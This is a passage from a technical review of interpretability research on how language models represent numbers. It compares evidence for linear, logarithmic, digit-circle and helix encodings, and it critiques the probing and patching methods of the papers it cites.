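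The share of predictions within 1 per cent of the true number is a better measure, and it stayed below half at every layer. The test is demanding, because 1 per cent is only 0.014 on a log₂ scale that runs from about 3 to 33. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models either store numbers imprecisely or also use a nonlinear code. Small neural networks trained as probes did no better than the linear probes, which gives little support to the idea of a nonlinear code. Zhu and colleagues also shifted activations along the probe's direction and counted any larger answer as a success, which tests order rather than spacing.

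Some later papers describe the work of Zhu and colleagues inaccurately. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, cite it for the common assumption that models space numbers uniformly. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, reports that Zhu and colleagues found linear targets to fit better than logarithmic ones, and offers to resolve the contradiction with AlQuabeh and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues made no such comparison, and their findings do not contradict those of AlQuabeh and colleagues on this point. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, reuse the log₂ target and describe it correctly.

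### Groups around powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues measured the spacing directly. They put numbers from groups around powers of ten, such as 981 to 1,020, into prompts of the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=", with random numbers in place of the letters. They recorded the activation on the last equals sign, kept only the cases where the model then repeated x, and projected the activations onto a single axis.

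To measure spacing, they averaged the positions in each group and fitted the steps between neighbouring groups to αβⁱ, where i is the group number. The scaling index β is the ratio of each step to the previous one. The gaps between successive powers of ten grow tenfold each time, so a linear scale gives β = 10. A logarithmic scale has equal steps and gives β = 1. If β is below 1, the steps shrink and the scale is more compressed than a logarithmic one.

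They found the axis with either PCA, which ignores the numbers' values, or PLS, which uses them. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random letter strings matched in length to the tokenised numbers. They ordered these strings by reading them as base-26 numbers, so longer strings mostly counted as larger.

| Model | Rank correlation, numbers (PCA) | β, numbers (PCA) | Rank correlation, letters (PCA) | β, numbers (PLS) |
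|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 1.93 |

With PCA, β is between 0.54 and 1.33 in every model, far closer to logarithmic than to even spacing. With PLS, β is higher in all six models, and for Mistral it exceeds 10, though with a standard deviation of 8. AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the method: PLS finds an axis that covaries with the raw numbers, so it favours one on which the largest numbers are far from the rest. The choice of axis can therefore change the apparent spacing of the same activations. PCA avoids this bias, but its first component captures only 31 to 60 per cent of the variance, so β describes only part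 of the arrangement. For Llama 3.1 8B, β means very little because the axis barely preserves the order of the numbers.

The letter strings have no numerical size, but they line up almost as well as the numbers in Pythia and Mistral, and better in Llama 3.1 8B. With PLS, the rank correlation for letters is at least 0.81 in every model. String length could therefore explain some of the order in the numbers. It could also produce the logarithmic spacing, because the average number of digits rises by about one from each power of ten to the next, and an axis that tracked only digit count would have a β of about 1. Two results favour a real number line. The first component explains about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much variance for numbers as for letters, and in GPT-2 and Llama 2 the order largely disappears when letters replace the digits.

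AlQuabeh and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries, and applied PLS to the activation on the question mark. The rank correlation was 0.84 for birth years and 0.63 for populations. Here they sorted the answers into four equally sized groups from lowest to highest, so a β of 1 no longer indicates a logarithm. They interpret a β of 0.50 for birth years as strong compression, but the grouping could also explain it. If each group contains the same number of people and most of the celebrities were born recently, the later groups cover fewer years, and the steps would shrink even on an evenly spaced scale.

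Fixed prompts may also make number representations look more orderly than they are in ordinary text. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, took numbers from web text and labelled each with its order of magnitude, from 0 for single digits to 8 for hundreds of millions. They studied two Gemma 2 models from Google and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. Linear probes predicted the label with an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on unseen text. But when they averaged the activations for each label and applied PCA to the nine averages, the labels showed no clear order. The first component explained 40 to 62 per cent of the variance, and four or five components were needed to reach 90 per cent.

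By contrast, the same models' representation of the column number in a table was almost one-dimensional. A model seems able to carry usable information about the size of a number without arranging numbers along its main direction of variation. Some of the disorder may come from the web text, where small numbers are often dates or list items and numbers in the millions are often sums of money, so the averages also differ in topic.

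### Weber's law and distances between numbers

Psychologists faced the question of spacing first. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber proposed that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed proportion of the starting amount. This proportion, ΔS/S, is called the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.2 can just tell 10 from 12 and 100 from 120.

A logarithmic scale produces Weber's law if two values become distinguishable once they are a fixed distance d apart on that scale. The condition is log(S + ΔS) − log S = log(1 + ΔS/S) = d, so ΔS/S is the same for every S. People show a related pattern with written digits, comparing 1 with 9 faster than 1 with 2, and 1 with 2 faster than 8 with 9. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes how such findings led to the idea of a logarithmically compressed mental number line. Shah and colleagues reported similar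 effects in language models' number representations in 2023, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026).

Cacioli's preprint applies these ideas to three instruction-tuned models. Cacioli planned to test Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and later added Qwen2.5 7B. Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and averaged the activations for each number. This gives a distance between the averaged activations for each of the 325 pairs of numbers.

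Cacioli then compared the measured distances with the distances each scale predicts. A linear scale predicts |n₁ − n₂|, which makes the gap from 100 to 1,000 a hundred times the gap from 1 to 10. A logarithmic scale predicts |log n₁ − log n₂|, which makes the two gaps equal. This method, representational similarity analysis, compares two lists of distances by rank correlation and doesn't require fitting an axis. In the Llama layers with the clearest pattern, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. Regressing the measured distances on the predictions gave an R² of 0.83 to 0.88 for the logarithmic scale and 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear one.

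The experiment also covered durations from one second to a year and lengths from one metre to 1,000 km. The logarithmic prediction beat the linear one in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of quantity and the upper 16 layers of each model. Qwen, tested only on numbers, gave the same result with weaker correlations.

This is the best evidence that the arrangement of numbers is compressed. Digit count doesn't explain the compression, since it accounted for only 8 to 15 per cent of the variance in distances, compared with 55 to 63 per cent for the logarithm of the number. Cacioli concedes that the method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions. For durations, a power law fitted better than the logarithm in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and layer. Distances can also follow a logarithmic pattern without the numbers lying on a straight line.

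The results for time and length are harder to interpret, because Cacioli wrote the quantities in mixed units, such as "5 minutes" and "2 hours". The activation came from the last token of each expression, which would normally be part of the unit in these examples. Two durations in minutes share a word and are also close on a logarithmic scale, so similarity between unit words could produce much of the pattern. The linear scale was also a weak alternative, because a year is 31.5 million seconds, which puts everything from a second to an hour at practically the same point.

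The models' answers only partly fit a logarithmic scale. Cacioli asked them which of two differently worded quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger. Llama's accuracy rose from 75 per cent when the larger was 1.05 times the smaller to 89 per cent when it was three times the smaller. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Qwen's estimate was 0.18, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.53. For Mistral, the absolute difference between the quantities predicted accuracy better than their ratio, even though its activations had the same logarithmic pattern.

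Even a constant Weber fraction would not prove that the scale is logarithmic, because an evenly spaced scale gives the same behaviour if its noise grows in proportion to the number. In a follow-up, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), Cacioli measured how much the activation for each of the 26 numbers varied between the five sentences. In Llama and Mistral, the variation shrank as the numbers grew. Along the main axis it fell roughly as n to the power −0.2, so the spread at 1,000 was about a quarter of that at 1. This counts against an evenly spaced scale with growing noise, although five sentences give only a rough estimate, and variation between sentences is not the same as noise within a computation.

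### Magnitudes that models compare wrongly

On durations and lengths, both Llama and Mistral were at chance, with 47 to 50 per cent correct. Cacioli concludes that a model can have the right geometry without being able to use it. But the mixed units complicate this result too, because comparing "1 year" with "200 days" requires a conversion. Cacioli's check found that two different durations in the same unit had more similar activations than the same duration in two units. The preregistered plan called for switching to single units in that case, but Cacioli didn't switch. The models' ability to compare durations in seconds therefore remains untested.

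In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model that converted both lengths to metres would compare 1.10 with 1.20. The models were accurate when the quantities differed greatly and much less accurate when they were close.

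Sasaki and colleagues tested what predicts how strongly Qwen3 4B prefers one length over another. The true difference on a shared logarithmic scale gave an R² of 0.69 over all pairs, but only 0.02 for lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. Two crude cues, which side has the larger numeral and which has the larger unit, predicted the preference better, with an R² of 0.82 over all pairs and 0.76 for the close ones. The cues conflict in pairs such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, and the model often gets these pairs wrong.

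They also replaced parts of the activation with parts from other prompts. Replacing the parts fitted to the differences in numerals and units changed the answer as predicted more often than replacing the parts fitted to the two converted lengths. Replacing the length parts still worked better than chance, so the models seem to contain some information about the lengths on a common scale, even though their answers depend more on the numerals and units.

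Models have similar trouble comparing numbers written in different notations, even without units. Yuchi and colleagues studied seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" A linear probe for log₂ of each number, trained on both notations together, had an R² above 0.998 on Mistral 7B, with a typical error of 2.3 per cent. A probe trained on the activations after the whole question identified the larger number 94 to 99 per cent of the time. When the models answered in words, after one worked example, they were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Mistral scored 50 per cent because it almost always chose the second number.

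The paper's title suggests that the models have compared the numbers but fail to report the result. The comparison probe alone doesn't establish this, because the probe may be doing the comparison. If the final activation contains readable copies of log a and log b, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and check the sign. Yuchi and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing pairs of numbers within about 15 per cent of each other. Comparing the two separately predicted magnitudes did no better than chance on these pairs, but the comparison probe did much better in four of the seven models. Those models' activations must contain more precise information about the pair than the two noisy estimates, and this could plausibly be the result of a comparison made by the model.

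Yuchi and colleagues also report that the models compare numbers in the same notation perfectly, so the failure is limited to mixed comparisons, and more worked examples improved those. GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model from 2025, got 94 per cent right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the small models' average from 57 to 92 per cent. Adding the comparison probe's error to the training objective raised it to 95 per cent, though one model did slightly worse. Yuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that better internal magnitudes cause better answers. But the added objective also trains the network directly on which number is larger, so the gain could come from extra practice at the task.

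The probes were sensitive to context. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on one notation and tested it on the other, R² fell to 0.56 in one direction and 0.34 in the other. A probe trained on both notations can therefore succeed even if the model doesn't store them on one shared axis. On numbers in scientific papers, R² was 0.51 and the typical error was 19 per cent, not far from Bassi and Tomar's results on web text.

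### Strong geometry and weak effects in the later layers

To test whether the models use the logarithmic scale, Cacioli fitted a ridge probe for log n and shifted activations along the probe's direction. The probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 averaged activations to fit. Unless those 26 points are arranged in an unusually restricted way, some set of weights will match any 26 targets exactly, even the right numbers in a shuffled order. The perfect fit at every layer (R² = 1.0) is therefore not evidence of how well any layer represents magnitude. As a check, Cacioli required the first principal component of the 26 averages to correlate with log n at above 0.80.

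The registered experiment used ordinary numerals and failed because both models answered at least 97 per cent of the questions correctly, leaving little room for change. (Mistral had scored 50 per cent on a separate test of ordinary numerals by always choosing the same position, which probably reflects the prompt more than an inability to compare numbers.) Cacioli then repeated the intervention with the harder questions about differently worded quantities. Shifting Llama's activation at layer 5 changed the probability of the answer by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about four times the effect of shifting it in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions.

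Cacioli infers that the layers with the clearest geometry are not the ones that perform the comparison. But the size of the late effect is uncertain, because the preprint's table gives it as 0.1 percentage points and the text gives it as 1.1. If 1.1 is correct, the late effect is more than a third of the early one. Many directions also match the 26 points as well as the fitted one does, so a weak effect may mean that the fitted direction was the wrong one for that layer.

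The Zhu and colleagues paper suggests another explanation. In their addition questions, replacing the activations on a number's own tokens strongly changed Mistral's answer before layer 14, but after layer 20 only the activations on the prompt's last token mattered. If comparisons work the same way, a shift on the number's token at layer 23 comes too late to have much effect, whatever the scale at that layer. Cacioli cites this paper as evidence that models retain numbers in late layers without using them, but the cited remark is about token positions. Zhu and colleagues found that most tokens after a number carry its value without affecting the answer.

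### Years measured from the present

The main claim of logarithmic spacing for calendar years comes from *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues borrowed a method from *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), which asked models to rate how similar pairs of numbers are. They had twelve models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtracted each rating from 1 and tried to predict the resulting distance in three ways.

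The first predictor is the difference between the logarithms of the two year numbers. The second is edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one year into the other. The third measures years from a reference year R, which Li and colleagues set to 2025. For two years on the same side of R, it is

|log|R − i| − log|R − j||,

and for years on opposite sides the two logarithms are added. On this measure, 1925 and 2015 are as far apart as 1525 and 1975, because in each pair one year is ten times as far from 2025 as the other. The formula has no value for 2025 itself, whose distance from the reference is zero.

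Li and colleagues report that the reference-year formula predicted the ratings best in most models, but their table shows it ahead in six of the twelve. The plain logarithm was best for two others and edit distance for another two. For the remaining two, both small Llama models, no formula explained anything. The reference-year formula had its clearest advantage over the plain logarithm in Llama 3.1 70B, with an R² of 0.58 against 0.49, and in GPT-4o, with 0.54 against 0.45. For Qwen2.5 72B the scores were 0.31 and 0.28.

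Across 1525 to 2524, the plain logarithm of the year correlates with the year at an R² of about 0.996, so in practice it stands in for even spacing. The comparison therefore bears on whether some models treat recent years as further apart than distant ones, and a few of the larger ones seem to. However, the control experiment, in which the models rated the same values as plain numbers, can't show that those numbers follow a logarithmic scale, because a linear one would have fitted about as well.

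Li and colleagues fixed the reference year because they thought that fitting it would mix up time with other properties of the numbers. They estimated it separately by looking for the stretch of neighbouring years that a model rated least similar to one another. In the five models with a fairly clear result, the estimate ranged from 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. A reference point in the recent past fits these estimates better than 2025 does.

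The spacing in a model's ratings could differ from the spacing inside the network, so Li and colleagues looked for neurons that responded more strongly to prompts beginning "Year:" than to the same digits after "Number:". In the larger models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest near the present and rose towards both the past and the future. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5 72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76 per cent of the variation for past years. That figure comes from a single layer chosen for its fit, and averaging can hide large differences between neurons. Distance from the present also doesn't preserve the order of years, since 2015 and 2035 get the same value, so a model would need another signal to separate past from future.

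They also trained linear probes on the activations during the rating task. In the Qwen models, the reference-year distance became easier to read in later layers, while the plain logarithmic distance became harder to read. In the larger Llama models, both were about equally readable by the final layers. These probes predicted the distance between two years in the prompt, which the model may compute for the rating it is about to give, so they don't show where each year lies in activation space when the model is doing something else, such as dating a song.

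For the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, edit distance predicted the ratings slightly better than either logarithm. By that measure, 1999 is one step from 1899 and four steps from 2000.

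## Written numbers: digits and periodic components beside magnitude

Edit distance can predict a model's ratings because the model receives a year as a numeral, and numerals can look alike without being close in value. Consecutive numbers can also look different, such as 199 and 200, which differ in every digit.

Models split numerals into tokens differently. Llama 3 8B has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B uses a separate token for each digit. When 199 is a single token, the input doesn't contain its digits separately, so the network has to learn from its training text that 199 comes just before 200 and ends in 9.

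*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, the source of Li and colleagues' rating method, compares edit distance with a numerical distance:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log(x + ε) − log(y + ε)|),

where ε = 0.0001 keeps the formula defined at zero. For positive whole numbers, d is practically one minus the ratio of the smaller to the larger. By this measure 199 and 200 are only 0.005 apart, though it takes three edits to turn one into the other. 199 and 999 are 0.80 apart, but one edit is enough. The paper covers six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cacioli summarises its finding as an entanglement of the two distances in the models' number representations. A model could produce such a mixture by storing digits alongside magnitude.

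### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, such as 823 or 633 instead of 833. A noisy magnitude code would produce errors close to the right answer, most commonly 832 and 834. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last. GPT-4o made similar errors on longer sums.

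They also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differ in one digit. The model got 94 per cent right when the units differed, 97 per cent when the tens differed and 92 per cent when the hundreds differed. On any magnitude scale that preserves order, pairs that differ in the hundreds should be easiest, because 121 is closer to 122 than to 921.

To look for digits in the activations, Levy and Geva fitted a circular probe for each digit position. It places digit d at the point

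(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)),

so that each digit is 36 degrees from the next, and 9 is next to 0. A regression finds the two rows of weights that bring the activation closest to this point. To read a digit, the researcher computes the angle of the predicted point, divides by 36 and rounds. A point near (−0.31, −0.95), at 252 degrees, gives a 7.

Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The base-10 probes recovered every digit of 91 per cent of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In Mistral's best layer they made no errors. Probes for every other base did much worse, usually scoring 20 per cent or less. Bases 9 and 11 need four digits for numbers of this size, just as base 10 does, so the number of digits can't explain the difference. The base-10 probes also worked to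 some extent on numbers written as words, although they were trained only on numerals. In Llama's best layer they identified 69 per cent of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty".

A probe that put all 2,000 numbers on a single circle was right less than 1 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence against a magnitude code, because neighbours on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart and a code could exist but be too imprecise to separate them.

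A linear map could arrange ten unrelated digit markers in a circle, much as it can arrange country labels into a map, so the digit probes' success doesn't prove that the digits lie on circles. PCA gives better evidence. Levy and Geva averaged the activations of all numbers with the same tens digit, and the averages formed a circular pattern in Llama's fifth layer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) also reports digit clusters and a circular layout in deeper layers. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that represent each three-digit number as a single token.

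Distances in a code made only of such circles would not match the differences between numbers. If every circle has a radius of 1, changing one digit by one step covers a distance of 0.62. Both 198 and 299 are therefore 0.62 from 199, while 200 is farther away, at 1.07, because all three digits change by one step.

Levy and Geva then tested whether Llama uses the circles. Reversing the sign of both coordinates rotates a digit by 180 degrees, which adds 5 to it without carrying, so doing this to the tens digit should change 375 to 325. They made such edits at layer 3 on prompts such as "375 + 0 =" for every number from 0 to 999. Llama gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and a close answer in about half. Guessing would succeed in 0.1 per cent of cases, and an edit along the direction of a linear probe for magnitude succeeded in less than 1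 per cent.

The model therefore uses something in these directions, but intervening on them gives poor control over its answers. Levy and Geva also had to multiply the reversed component by 19, the largest factor they could use before the model stopped answering with numbers. They suggest that the activations may contain other copies of the number, or that some information moves on before layer 3.

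### Sums built from waves

For a number n, the waves cos(2πn/10) and sin(2πn/10) can be pictured together as a circle. Both repeat every time n increases by ten. Researchers call the components of an activation that follow a few such waves Fourier features, after the mathematical method of splitting a signal into waves of different periods.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied how GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, adds numbers. They fine-tuned it on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7 per cent right. They then looked at how each layer changed the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible answer. Across the possible answers, these changes contained strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, together with much longer ones.

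For 15 + 93, the long waves raise the scores of all numbers near 108. A wave of period 2 raises the scores of even numbers, and a wave of period 10 raises those of 98, 108, 118 and so on. The sum of the five strongest waves peaks at 108. The long waves can be imprecise because the short ones separate the remaining candidates.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short waves from the two parts of every layer: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, which contains the layer's neurons. They counted waves as long if their period was above about 10.4. The table gives the accuracy that remained.

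| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model typically got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6. The MLPs therefore contribute most to estimating the size of the answer, while attention contributes more to determining the last digit.

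GPT-2 XL trained only on addition, starting from random weights, had no such short waves. It reached 94.4 per cent accuracy and was often off by one, as expected from a magnitude code. By contrast, 93 per cent of the wrong answers from GPT-J, an open model from 2021, were off by a multiple of 10, as were all those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the two OpenAI models, this is only indirect evidence of short waves, because Zhou and colleagues could not inspect their activations.

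### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, put magnitude and waves into one formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activation on the first number's token as

h(a) = C B(a)ᵀ,
B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

B(a) has nine entries, and C is a matrix that gives each entry its own vector in activation space. With one period, the points wind around a circle while moving steadily along a line, which makes a helix. Four periods give four circles and one shared line. The table lists the entries for three numbers, with the cosine before the sine.

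| Term | 39 | 40 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 39 | 40 | 90 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Period 10 | (0.81, −0.59) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Period 100 | (−0.77, 0.64) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (0.81, −0.59) |

The numbers 39 and 40 are close on the linear term and the circle of period 100, but opposite on the circle of period 2, which separates odd from even. The numbers 40 and 90 share the same position on all the short-period circles and differ only on the linear term and the circle of period 100.

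Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted C by regression and tested the result by patching. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix's prediction for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The table's other columns show the same test with the real activation, with the circles alone, with the real activation's first nine principal components, and with a polynomial in nine powers of a. The figures are for GPT-J at the best layer for each method.

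| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles alone | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

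For addition, the helix recovers most of the effect of the real activation, while the polynomial, which can follow a smoothly curved magnitude scale, recovers less than half. Removing the helix's directions from the activation damages addition about as much as removing the whole activation, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no useful effect. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the periodic terms to add.

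Dropping the linear term has little effect, but GPT-J may still use magnitude. All the numbers are below 100, so each has its own place on the circle of period 100, which can serve as a coarse magnitude scale. For division by 5, where the size of the number matters more, the polynomial does as well as the helix. On three of the six tasks, the helix does worse than the principal components, so the activations contain useful structure that the helix doesn't capture.

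Numbers placed on circles can be added by adding their angles. For 39 + 25, the angles on the circle of period 10 are 324 and 180 degrees. Their sum is 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees and represents a 4. On the circle of period 100, the angles are 140.4 and 90 degrees, and their sum, 230.4 degrees, represents 64. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models compute sums this way and call the method the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention copies the two numbers' helices to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

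They could not isolate the step that combines the angles. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which may also use other methods. The formula also has a limited range. In GPT-J, the first principal component jumps at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to have a separate arrangement.

### Similar waves in different models

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, looked for waves in the input embeddings of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. Input embeddings are the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The probe compares an embedding with a pattern of sine and cosine waves for each number from 0 to 999, so it can identify numbers absent from its training data. It identified these unseen numbers almost perfectly in every model except OLMo 2 32B, and always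 did better than a linear probe.

A linear probe can estimate a number's size very well and still fail the test that Kadlčík and colleagues used, which rounds the probe's prediction and counts only exact matches. For numbers from 0 to 999, a probe with an R² of 0.997 has a typical error of about 16, so its rounded prediction would be exactly right about once in forty tries. Failing this test therefore does not by itself contradict the finding of Zhu and colleagues that models encode numbers linearly, although Kadlčík and colleagues say it does.

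OLMo 2 32B was the one exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, yet it got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong. Either wavelike embeddings are not necessary for accurate addition, or this model builds the waves in later layers. In a small test on the 1B version of Llama 3, Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of the four numbers that the probe misread (0, 4, 977 and 999) to fit the pattern. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent.

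Several of the same researchers followed up with *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025). They ranked the waves in each model's number embeddings by strength and found that the 63 strongest were the same in every model. They also probed all layers of six models on numbers in ordinary sentences, and most of the wave-based probes were over 90 per cent accurate. Probes trained on such sentences also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on sentences.

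Periodic components in a model's number representations do not guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's last digit from them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained several small networks on the same text and fitted linear probes for each number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10). A transformer, the usual design for language models, scored 85 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). An LSTM, an older design, scored no better than chance, even though its peak at period 10 was stronger.

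A peak shows that the average embeddings of numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on are some distance apart, but not how widely numbers with the same ending scatter around their average. If they scatter widely in the directions that separate the averages, the groups overlap and no linear probe can tell them apart. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe can't beat chance without a peak, but that even an arbitrarily strong peak doesn't guarantee that it will. Linear probes identified the last digit almost perfectly in the large pretrained models they tested, which had up to 671 billion parameters.

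### What a linear probe leaves out

Commercial embedding models, like those that Feuerstein and colleagues used, also give an excellent linear readout of numbers, although their vectors mostly vary in other ways. Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*. For decimals between 0 and 1, a linear model recovered the number with an R² of at least 0.95, but the first principal component explained only 3 to 29 per cent of the variance. The abstract gives 40 per cent as the maximum across all their data, although their table has one value of 44 per cent. Negative numbers made the readout less reliable. With both positive and negative integers, R² fell as low as 0.48 for Google's model, and the first component mainly separated the two signs.

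Davies and colleagues argue that a single quantity needs only one dimension, so they treat the remaining variance as noise. But a perfect helix would fail their test too. If the linear term and each of the four circles have the same variance over the numbers from 0 to 99, and all nine terms are at right angles, the first principal component explains only about 27 per cent of the variance, even though the vector depends only on the number. A low share therefore doesn't show whether the remaining variance is noise or information about the digits. In a decimal with twenty places, most digits hardly affect the value, but an embedding of the text may still record them.

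This is also why a linear probe can succeed on a helix and miss most of its structure. If the nine vectors in C are independent, some set of weights gives 1 on the linear term's vector and 0 on the other eight. A probe with those weights returns a and does not detect the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured how well addition works without the circles. They fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, added pairs of numbers by adding their positions on the line, and took the nearest number as the answer. For answers below 100, this was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The low score is expected, because the line misplaces a typical number by about 1.6, so the error in a sum is about 2.2, and the answer is right only if that error is under 0.5.

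The evidence for a compressed magnitude scale doesn't rule out periodic terms either. Cacioli planned to look for them only if the magnitude scales fitted poorly, which never happened. The choice of numbers would also have hidden them. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in 0 and the other is 15. Those 16 share the same position on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10.

The digit circles and the helix overlap even more. The helix's circle of period 10 is the circle for the units digit, and its circles of periods 2 and 5 also depend only on that digit. The accounts differ about the tens. On a true tens-digit circle, 30 to 39 share one point and 40 is 36 degrees away, while on the circle of period 100 each number is 3.6 degrees from the next. Levy and Geva's probe can't distinguish the two for two-digit numbers, because it can rotate the circle of period 100 by 16.2 degrees. Every number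 is then within 16.2 degrees of the point for its tens digit, and any error under 18 degrees rounds to the correct digit. A better test would be whether the activations for 39 and 40 differ more in these directions than those for 38 and 39.

If a model uses both magnitude and circles, an edit has to change both. Moving 39 by one unit along the linear term gives it the magnitude of 40, but the circles still encode a number that ends in 9. This may be why Zhu and colleagues could make answers larger by shifting activations along a probe's direction, while Levy and Geva's linear edit almost never produced the exact number they wanted. Reversing a single digit circle also changes only one component, because the magnitude stays the same.

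## Curved encodings, and why a linear probe can still read them

The number helix curves through nine dimensions, but a linear probe can still read the number from it with a weighted sum because one of its nine terms is the number itself. For any curved encoding, a linear probe can recover exactly those functions of the quantity that are weighted sums of the encoding's terms.

### What a weighted sum can recover

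Any encoding that stays within d dimensions has the form

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z),

where the u's are fixed vectors, none of them a combination of the others, and the f's are ordinary functions of the value z. For the helix, the u's are the nine vectors in the matrix C, and the f's are the number and its waves. A linear probe with weights w and constant b computes

w·φ(z) + b = (w·u₁)f₁(z) + (w·u₂)f₂(z) + … + (w·u_d)f_d(z) + b.

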